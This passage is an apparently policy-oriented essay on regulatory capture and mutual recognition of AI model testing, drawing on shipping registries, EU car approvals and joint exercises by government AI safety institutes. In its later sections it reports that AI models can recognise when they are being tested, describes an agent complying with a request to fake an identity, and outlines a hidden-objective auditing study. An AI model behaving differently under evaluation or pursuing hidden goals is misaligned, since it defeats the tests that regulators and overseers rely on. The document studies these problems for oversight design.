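Shipowners can choose their regulator, which aircraft makers can hardly do. Open registries accept ships whose owners have no other connection with the registering country, and they compete for business. In 2018 Transparency International found 52 per cent of the world's commercial fleet registered in Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas. Because members' dues to the IMO depend mainly on tonnage, those five also paid 43.5 per cent of its funding from member states.

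Companies run some of these registries. InfluenceMap reported that an American firm operates the Marshall Islands' registry, helps to represent the country at the IMO, and provides about a tenth of the government's yearly revenue, excluding aid. A government in that position has a reason to keep shipowners happy.

The shipowner chooses and pays the classification society that surveys the ship on behalf of the flag state. The societies also sell services to shipyards and owners, and some market their own ship designs. At the IMO, their trade body made more submissions than every member state except the United States, Japan and Germany. The societies therefore help write the rules that they check ships against.

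The standard cautionary example is the *Erika*, a 24-year-old Maltese-flagged tanker that broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled thousands of tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The Italian classification society RINA had certified it. French courts convicted RINA, the owner, the manager and the oil company Total, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

### Choosing an approval authority for diesel cars

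Before the diesel emissions scandal, a carmaker could apply to the approval authority of any EU country, and the other countries had to accept the result. The carmaker also chose and paid the firm that ran the tests. Luxembourg, which has no big carmaker, approved some of Audi's cars.

In September 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, most of them in Europe, where authorities had approved the cars. The discovery came from outside the recognition system, after researchers at West Virginia University measured exhaust gases on the road and American regulators demanded an explanation.

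The rules made it hard for one EU country to correct another's mistake, because only the authority that had granted an approval could withdraw it. In 2016 Germany complained that some Fiat diesels reduced their emissions controls after about 22 minutes, while the official test lasted about 20. Italy, which had approved the cars, disagreed. German officials could protest and ask the European Commission to mediate, but they could not cancel the approval.

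These cases are weaker evidence that companies shop for a lenient authority than people often suppose, because Volkswagen got most of its approvals from Germany and Fiat got its from Italy. The more common problem was probably national authorities going easy on their own country's industry, and mutual recognition extended their approvals across the EU. An AI agreement would face the same danger, since the American and Chinese governments would be approving companies they regard as national assets.

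The EU reformed the system with a 2018 regulation that has applied since September 2020. The Commission can now test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. Each country must check a minimum number of vehicles already on the market, roughly one for every 40,000 registered the year before. Carmakers still choose the authority that approves their cars and pay for the tests.

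### Why the weakest approver sets the standard

An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and authorities in three countries would catch it with probabilities of 90, 80 and 40 per cent. The developer knows which authority is weakest and would rather not have the flaw found.

| Arrangement | Chance that someone catches the flaw |
|---|---|
| Every country runs its own test, and the tests fail independently | 98.8% |
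| An international body picks one authority at random, and all accept its result | 70% |
| The developer picks the weakest authority, but a country that would catch 45 per cent of flaws with a lighter check looks again | 67% |
| The developer picks the weakest authority, and all accept its result | 40% |

Under full recognition, the two stricter authorities have no practical effect. They also lose fees and work to the lenient one, which gives them a reason to relax their standards. The lighter second check, which corresponds to what aviation authorities call validation, recovers about half of the loss.

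The calculation exaggerates in some ways. Separate tests do not fail independently if everyone uses the same flawed method, so the first figure is too high. Companies also have reasons to avoid a lenient authority, because customers and insurers may distrust its certificates. Most shipowners do not register with the worst flags. But the owners of bad ships, which a safety system exists mainly to catch, have the strongest reason to do so.

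Minimum standards for joining help only if somebody keeps checking that members meet them. An authority can qualify with good staff and then lose them, or come under a government that wants its national champion approved quickly.

### Port inspections as the correction

Countries use port state control, the inspection of foreign ships in port, to catch ships whose flag states enforce the rules poorly. A single inspection catches only one bad ship, but inspections do more when ports pool their results, as European countries have done since 1982 under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, which Canada later joined.

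The group ranks flags on white, grey and black lists, based on how often inspectors have detained their ships over three years. It also rates classification societies and shipping companies. Inspectors use these ratings to decide which ships to board. They inspect high-risk ships about every six months, while low-risk ships may go two years or more without an inspection. A ship that is detained repeatedly can lose access to the region's ports. Shipowners who choose a lenient flag therefore lose time and money, which gives them a reason to avoid such flags that recognition alone does not provide.

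Inspectors under the Paris agreement detained ships in about 4 per cent of some 17,000 inspections in 2024, slightly more than the year before. The US Coast Guard detained about 1 per cent of the ships it examined. The two regimes select ships differently and may set different thresholds for detention, so their rates can't be compared directly as measures of ship quality. Both figures also leave out defects that an inspector could not see.

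Open registries do not always rank badly. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have long been on the white list, though Panama dropped to the grey list in 2023. The black list has mostly contained smaller registries such as those of Cameroon, Comoros and Tanzania. The big registries have reputations to protect, in large part because port inspections make a bad reputation expensive.

Port state control works only on ships that need to use the inspecting countries' ports. Since 2022, many old tankers carrying Russian oil have moved to obscure registries such as Gabon's. They load in Russia and unload in Asia, so European inspectors rarely board them.

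An AI agreement could copy the ranking. Governments would test models already on their markets, compare the results with the certificates, and publish how often each authority's approvals were wrong. A poor score would mean more testing for every model that authority approved. This would be easier than inspecting ships in one respect, because a government can buy access to a model at any time. But Volkswagen's software passed its tests by recognising them, and researchers have found that AI models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, even though nobody programmed them to. Safeguard clauses, which let a country act against a faulty product, are of little use until someone finds the fault.

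### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The EU's AI Act leaves much of its technical detail to JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. Once the Commission formally accepts one of the committee's standards, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. A paragraph in a standard on how to measure a system's accuracy can therefore matter as much as a clause that parliament debated at length.

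In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members on the committee and found that just over half worked for companies or consultancies. Microsoft and IBM had four members each. Civil society groups accounted for about 9 per cent of the membership.

Those numbers measure attendance, not influence, and the campaigners wanted to find influence. An engineer from Microsoft may also know more about testing software than anyone else in the room. Still, attendance matters in a body that works by consensus over several years, because each member's organisation has to pay for their time. A large company can afford to send four people, while a patients' group might struggle to send one.

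JTC 21 works on high-risk uses, not on frontier models. Developers also had access to the experts who drafted the code of practice for those models, including through workshops with the people leading the work. But Meta's refusal to sign the code suggests companies did not get everything they wanted.

The EU's approach to approval varies in the same way. A maker of a high-risk system that needs outside certification can choose among the testing bodies that member states have designated, much as carmakers choose an authority. Developers of frontier models have no such choice, because the Commission's AI Office supervises all of them. This prevents them from shopping for a lenient supervisor, but it also means that industry would need to capture only one office.

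### A standards authority that the developers run

The leading American developers are planning to write standards themselves. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has yet explained what it could do if a company broke the rules.

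The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. The industry funds FINRA, which writes rules, inspects firms and can expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. The Cato Institute calls the SEC the public backstop because it reviews FINRA's rules and keeps authority over consequential decisions.

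Federal supervision has been part of the idea of a FINRA for AI since Thomas (2026) proposed it in April. In the version that the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) quotes, Thomas would make membership compulsory, give the rules the force of law, let a government agency veto the body's actions, and allow appeals to that agency and then to the federal courts. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, published a similar plan on 14 July, also with federal supervision, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

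The Trump administration worked on its own version that month. Claims Journal (2026) reported that it was unclear who would pay for the new agency, which assessments it would require, or what the SEC would do. The companies' plan for federal oversight then stalled, Stan writes, when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the companies went ahead without it.

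The part of the FINRA model that remains is the most open to capture. Companies would write the rules and presumably pay the staff, no public agency could overrule them, and a developer that disliked a standard could apparently leave. The plan to certify auditors could add to this risk. Under the White House Accord, companies hire their own outside auditors. If the new authority certified those auditors, developers would control both the list of auditors and the choice from it.

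Critics disagree about what is wrong with a FINRA-style self-regulator for AI. Bill Gates thinks self-regulation is not enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg has criticised the idea that the labs can police themselves. The Washington Legal Foundation objects from the opposite side and calls FINRA unconstitutional. A federal appeals court gave that argument some support in 2024, when it stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. A purely voluntary body would largely avoid the constitutional problem because it would have no public power to misuse, but for the same reason it could not stop a reckless member.

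The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) gives the best argument for some kind of industry body: frontier AI moves faster than federal rule-making. Such a body could be useful for developing test methods and a common format for incident reports, where the companies know the most and have less reason to cheat. Foreign governments should be much more careful about accepting its certificates. If they waived their own checks because it had approved a model, they would repeat Europe's mistake with the 737 MAX, this time without a public regulator behind the approval.

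### What joint inspections, open records and new funding rules would change

Joint inspections would do the most to prevent captured approvals. After the second MAX crash, the FAA invited EASA and the authorities of eight countries to review the original certification together, as BloombergQuint's *Europe Says 737 Max Won’t Fly Until Its Design Review Complete* reported. An AI agreement could bring in foreign inspectors before an accident. If Britain's AI Security Institute sent two testers to join an American evaluation, developers would find it harder to persuade the home regulator to overlook a bad result. Rotating the visiting testers would make them harder to influence. Secrecy is the obstacle, because the United States might admit British testers but not Chinese ones. Governments are least likely to allow the inspections that would reassure the world most.

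Open records would help with drafting, but records of votes matter least, because the IMO prefers consensus, holds few votes, and does most of its bargaining in working groups. Psaraftis and Kontovas suggest publishing who speaks in every meeting and who employs them. They would also limit each company to one delegation, stop advisers from speaking for governments, and bar a company from bidding for a study if its staff helped to specify it. Even modest openness met resistance in 2018, when a group including the United States, Britain, Japan, Panama and the Marshall Islands did not want a reform working group to discuss access to information or the role of industry.

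Publicity can also expose governments to retaliation, a risk its supporters tend to overlook. Before the 2025 vote on shipping emissions, Washington threatened countries that supported the framework, and a full public record would help a powerful government identify which countries to punish. An AI treaty body could publish company affiliations and written proposals at once, but release the record of what each government said only after the rule had been adopted or dropped. Voters would have to wait to learn what their government said, but small states could speak more freely.

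Changes to funding have the best experimental evidence. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned an auditor at random, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund and whose measurements might be checked by a second team. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit on smoke particles, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the change in funding mattered by itself.

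An AI agreement could do much the same. Every frontier developer would pay a levy into a common fund, and the treaty body would assign the tester. Developers could then no longer choose a lenient authority, and testers would not fear losing a customer. The scheme would be harder to run than in Gujarat, because only a few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and some of them depend on developers for access.

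The treaty body would need its own money too. The IMO bases its dues on tonnage. If an AI body based its dues on computing capacity, the United States would pay most of the budget and could threaten to withhold its share. The UN limits any one member's share of its regular budget to 22 per cent, and an AI body could set a similar cap. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, propose a trust fund, like the one that supports the UN's climate panel, to help poorer governments, researchers and civil society take part in AI talks. Such a fund would allow more people who do not work for a developer to take part. To argue with the developers' experts, they would also need staff who understand the tests, who are much harder to find than travel funding.

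## Comparability: can one country's AI test stand for another's?

Two testers who are honest, well paid and independent of the developer can still disagree about the same AI model. Mutual recognition rests on the assumption that such disagreements are rare. Japan can accept a German approval of a headlamp partly because a light meter in Munich gives nearly the same reading as one in Tokyo. Since late 2024, government testers have been checking whether AI tests give similarly consistent results across countries.

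They have done most of this work through NAAIMES, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member, so the network's exercises cannot show whether American and Chinese testers would agree, which is the comparison a global agreement would need most.

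### Three countries test one model, November 2024

In the pilot published by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with published weights. They used public tests on which good models already scored well, because they wanted to compare methods.

One test was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The American, British and Singaporean teams all showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The United States measured 96.4 per cent accuracy and Singapore 89.9 per cent, so Singapore recorded almost three times as many wrong answers. After sharing their code and transcripts, the teams traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's output and to how their software extracted the final answer. Singapore's figure rose to 96.2 per cent after the fix, and Britain's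 was 94.8 per cent.

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, Llama scored 82.7 for the American team, 77.5 for Singapore's and 73.3 for Britain's. This time the scores differed because of effort rather than a bug. The American team let the model reason before answering and spent longer refining its instructions, while the other two gave it only basic ones. A law imposing extra duties on any model scoring above 80 would have covered Llama in the United States but not in Britain or Singapore.

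### Ten languages, February 2025

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, many of them harmful requests, and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on them in ten languages. Singapore ran every test. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computing set-ups. A third AI model labeled each answer acceptable or unacceptable, and people who knew the languages checked the labels.

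*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. The disagreement rate exceeded 5 per cent in six of the ten languages. Most often, the model gave a warning and then the harmful information, and the judge passed the answer. The two models' average scores were about 11 points apart, so a lenient judge could change which of them looked safer.

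Some disagreements came from differences between countries rather than from testing skill. Canadian reviewers of the Cantonese answers noticed that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, meant to test respect for copyright, no longer worked. Eliot's copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016 but lasts until the end of 2035 in Britain. A better grading guide cannot remove that difference, because the correct answer depends on the country.

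The exercise also covered hacking. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), members agreed on prompts and settings before they started, which saved time reconciling results afterwards. But Britain ran the hacking tests alone, so the exercise did not show whether a second laboratory would have got the same results.

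### AI agents, July 2025

Nine members, not including the United States, then tested agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in several steps. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent behaved safely in about 46 per cent of cases on average and the other in about 23 per cent.

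Agents proved harder to judge than chat. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Both were usually too lenient. The reviewers did not always agree with one another either. They had to decide, for example, whether an agent did anything wrong by sending a patient's data to a doctor without anonymising it.

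Britain led the hacking tests. With Australia and the EU's AI Office, it ran two open-weight models on 40 hard puzzles, called Cybench, and 79 easier ones, called Intercode, with ten attempts at each. The testers then changed one setting at a time:

- **Text budget.** Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes.
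- **Prompts and tools.** Adding instructions to reason, or removing a single tool, made no significant difference.
- **Temperature.** Raising this setting, which makes a model's output more random, hurt one of the two models. Seah and colleagues name it as Model E, but UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the official summary, names it as Model F.

The results suggest that small changes of method make little difference, although more capable models might have made use of the larger budget. Luck mattered more, because the models often solved a puzzle on one attempt and failed it on another. This happened with 57 per cent of the Intercode puzzles for one model and 49 per cent for the other. If an agent solves a puzzle three times in ten, a tester who allows one attempt will probably report that it can't solve the puzzle, while one who allows ten and counts any success has a 97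 per cent chance of reporting that it can.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* which institute did what in all three exercises. The leading institutes always ran the models. Canada and Kenya have no documented role in running them in any exercise, although both did translation, annotation and analysis, and Kenya wrote new fraud tasks. A country in that position could accept a foreign result but would struggle to check it. Adan and colleagues also found no published exercise by the network after July 2025.

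### The same test in two laboratories, June 2026

Singapore and South Korea have since come closest to testing the assumption behind mutual recognition, that one country's test can stand for another's. For *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), each country's institute wrote six office and customer-service scenarios, such as arranging a meeting without revealing that the company might sue its guests. Both institutes then ran all twelve on the same three models, ten times per scenario. They used the same marking criteria and AI judge, but each built its own testing software.

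| Scenarios and model | Fully safe runs, Singapore's laboratory | Fully safe runs, Korea's laboratory | Fully safe and correct, Singapore's laboratory | Fully safe and correct, Korea's laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's, Model A | 52% | 57% | 17% | 15% |
| Singapore's, Model B | 100% | 98% | 58% | 35% |
| Singapore's, Model C | 55% | 47% | 23% | 27% |
| Korea's, Model A | 46% | 40% | 21% | 20% |
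| Korea's, Model B | 60% | 53% | 36% | 32% |
| Korea's, Model C | 37% | 38% | 19% | 18% |

Baek and colleagues stress how hard it was to reproduce results with independently built software, but the results in the table are more encouraging. The two laboratories' safety scores were never more than eight points apart, and both found Model B the safest on both sets of scenarios. Their scores on the combined measure were within five points of each other in five of six cases.

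The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where the combined figures were 58 and 35 per cent. Chance would seldom produce a gap that wide. Model B handled the data safely in nearly every run in both laboratories, so the gap comes from how often it finished the job correctly. This is a problem for tests of dangerous abilities, because they also measure whether a model can finish a job.

An agent that fails early can also look safe. Korea's testers could not assess 19 per cent of the safety criteria for Model C on their own scenarios because the agent never reached the risky step. The figure in Singapore's laboratory was 2.5 per cent.

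These conditions were favourable because the two institutes were friendly and had written the criteria together. Two rivals working from a treaty text would probably agree less.

### What the network agrees on

In February 2026 the members listed eight points of consensus, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Testers should state their aims in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures. Five questions stayed open:

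1. Should every test rest on a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm?
2. What should testers with little money or time do first?
3. Which details should they publish?
4. How flexible should report templates be?
5. How should they test a whole AI system, as opposed to the model inside it?

The third and fifth of these bear directly on recognition, since a regulator needs to know what a foreign tester examined and how.

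In July the network followed with its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Members agreed that testers comparing models should always mark answers with the same criteria and judges. They did not require the same prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. They also advised testers to tune prompts on one part of a test and report results only from another, and to check AI judges' marks against human ones.

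The guidance applies to tests that software can mark, such as multiple-choice questions. It does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, or the interpretation of results. These would matter most to a government deciding whether to admit a frontier model. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network will turn to agents next.

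Two laboratories could get identical results from an AI test, and those results could still mislead the regulators who rely on them, because test results often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world. The 2026 International AI Safety Report calls this problem an "evaluation gap". *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* summarises the causes as inflated scores or test conditions that differ too much from normal use.

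### Why an aircraft is easier

The wing of a new airliner must bear one and a half times the heaviest load expected in service for at least three seconds. It either holds or breaks, regardless of which result the engineer wants. By contrast, an AI model's test result depends on the prompts, tools, computing budget and the tester's persistence. Specialists call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and a failure to elicit something dangerous may show only that the tester stopped too soon.

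Aircraft makers also need approval before they change a certified design. An AI developer can replace a model's standing instructions, safety filters or tools overnight without changing the product's name. NAAIMES warns that the same model can also perform differently depending on which company hosts it, because some hosts limit how much text the model can take in or store its weights less precisely to save money. A certificate may therefore describe a version of the model that few customers are using.

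Some models also behave differently when they notice they are being tested. In the July 2025 exercise, an agent asked to invent a false identity and apply for an American social security number complied, then remarked that such simulations should be used responsibly. NAAIMES asks testers to report remarks like this, but adds that a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 statement with more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, warned that this awareness erodes trust in some assessments. Two laboratories could get the same result because the model had recognised both tests.

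Aviation mostly avoids the problem of secrecy because anyone can read how strong a wing must be. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on the website of Canada's industry ministry (ISED), Canada's AI safety institute argues that evaluators should give others enough information to understand and trust their results. But UK AISI notes that the Canadian institute would withhold test questions about biological, chemical or nuclear hazards, along with methods of breaking safeguards. Publishing this material could help attackers, and developers could train their models on the questions. A foreign regulator would then have to accept the result of a test it had not seen.

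Released model weights have no equivalent of a flag state. Because nobody can recall the copies or stop users from removing the safeguards, approval before release would need to cover altered versions too. Bengio and colleagues therefore want developers to find out, before publishing the weights, what a model can do after someone retrains it for harm.

### What should the certificate cover?

Approving the model makes it clear exactly what was tested. A developer can compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, and testers in two countries can use it to confirm that they have the same model. When the weights are published, they are the only part of the system that stays fixed. But a certificate for the model alone doesn't cover the filters, tools and instructions that determine much of what users can do with it.

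Approving the deployed system would be more informative. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* argues that tests must fit a system's purpose and reflect how real users interact with it. That makes the results harder to use in another country. A hospital in Nairobi would learn little from a test of a Korean bank's customer assistant, even if the hospital and the bank used the same model. The bank may also change its assistant every week.

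The third candidate is the developer's safety process, which covers who decides on a release, what tests come first, how the company protects its weights and what happens after an incident. Drug regulators work this way when they rely on each other's factory inspections. A process changes more slowly than a model, and auditors can check it from records and interviews without agreeing on the best way to test for hacking ability. But a good process, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, does not prove that any particular model is safe.

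The most workable approach is probably to combine a recognised audit of the process with a file on each major model that foreign regulators can read but need not accept as proof of safety. The file would identify the exact version, its tools and settings, the tests and the results. It would lapse if the developer changed any of these by more than an agreed amount. The new UN rules for driverless vehicles similarly combine an audited management system with a safety case.

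### How to make results comparable

National measurement institutes have solved a related problem. Since 1999 they have recognised each other's calibration certificates under an arrangement based on regular comparisons. Several institutes measure the same object, such as a reference mass, and submit their results before seeing anyone else's. They then publish how much the results differed, which gives regulators evidence of each institute's competence.

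AI testers could start with shared reference tests, run on an open-weight model that everyone can download and nobody will update. A laboratory that could not reproduce the known result within a stated margin would know its set-up was faulty. The American, British and Singaporean teams found their GSM8K bug in roughly this way. Some of the tests should be new to the laboratories, or the laboratories will tune their software to the expected answers.

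Blind comparisons would be more demanding, because they would test judgement as well as software. One might run as follows:

1. A coordinating institute prepares several versions of a model and plants a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill in some of them.
2. Each laboratory gets the same access, budget and deadline, and writes down its plan before starting.
3. Each submits a verdict on every version, with its degree of confidence.
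4. The coordinator publishes how often each laboratory missed the planted skill or reported one that was not there.

In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not. The result comes from one model and four teams, but it suggests that two equally skilled testers can disagree if one has less access.

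Any recognition agreement should therefore cover access to models. At present, developers mostly decide who may test an unreleased model and how deeply. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the model, lead at least one part of the test, and have the right to publish. An agreement could also set the minimum access testers need before other countries must accept their results. For tests of dangerous abilities, that could mean a version of the model without safeguards. Developers will worry about leaks, so the tests might have to take place on the developer's premises or in a secure government facility.

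Accreditation could then build on these comparisons. ISO/IEC 17025, the usual standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to show that its methods are valid and to assess measurement uncertainty. An accreditation body could probably apply it now to the automated tests in the NAAIMES guidance. But the network has not yet agreed how to test how much a model helps someone build a weapon, so the body would have little to check a laboratory's work on those tests against.

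### What could be recognised first

**Incident reports** need the least agreement because they record what happened, so no second laboratory has to reproduce anything. If governments aligned their definitions and deadlines, one report could satisfy several regulators. The home authority would need permission to pass on confidential details, and the other regulators would need a right to ask questions.

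**Security audits** could follow, because auditors already know how to check who can access a file and whether anyone would notice an intruder. About thirty countries accept each other's security certificates for products such as firewalls under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, but since 2014 it has covered only the two lowest of seven levels of scrutiny, unless the certificate follows a common specification that members wrote together. An AI version would probably have to begin as modestly, with basic protection of model weights, and leave defences against foreign intelligence services to each state.

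**Audits of safety processes** would take longer to recognize, since few exist and those in Illinois do not start until 2028. Regulators could prepare by agreeing on a common checklist and sending observers to each other's first audits. A foreign audit could replace a domestic one once both sides had seen auditors reach similar findings about the same company.

A test that finds a dangerous ability in an AI model is easier for another country to rely on than a test that finds none. Suppose British testers get a model to carry out a working cyberattack. Korean testers can repeat the attack from the transcript, and they have good reason to act even before repeating it. If the British testers fail, Korea learns only that they failed with the time, tools and access they had. Governments should therefore not yet agree to accept each other's all-clears, but they could agree now to take each other's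 warnings seriously, much as aviation authorities must respond to a directive from the country that designed an aircraft.

A general certificate that a frontier model is safe to release would be the last to qualify for mutual recognition. For open-weight models it may never qualify, because nobody could undo a mistaken release.
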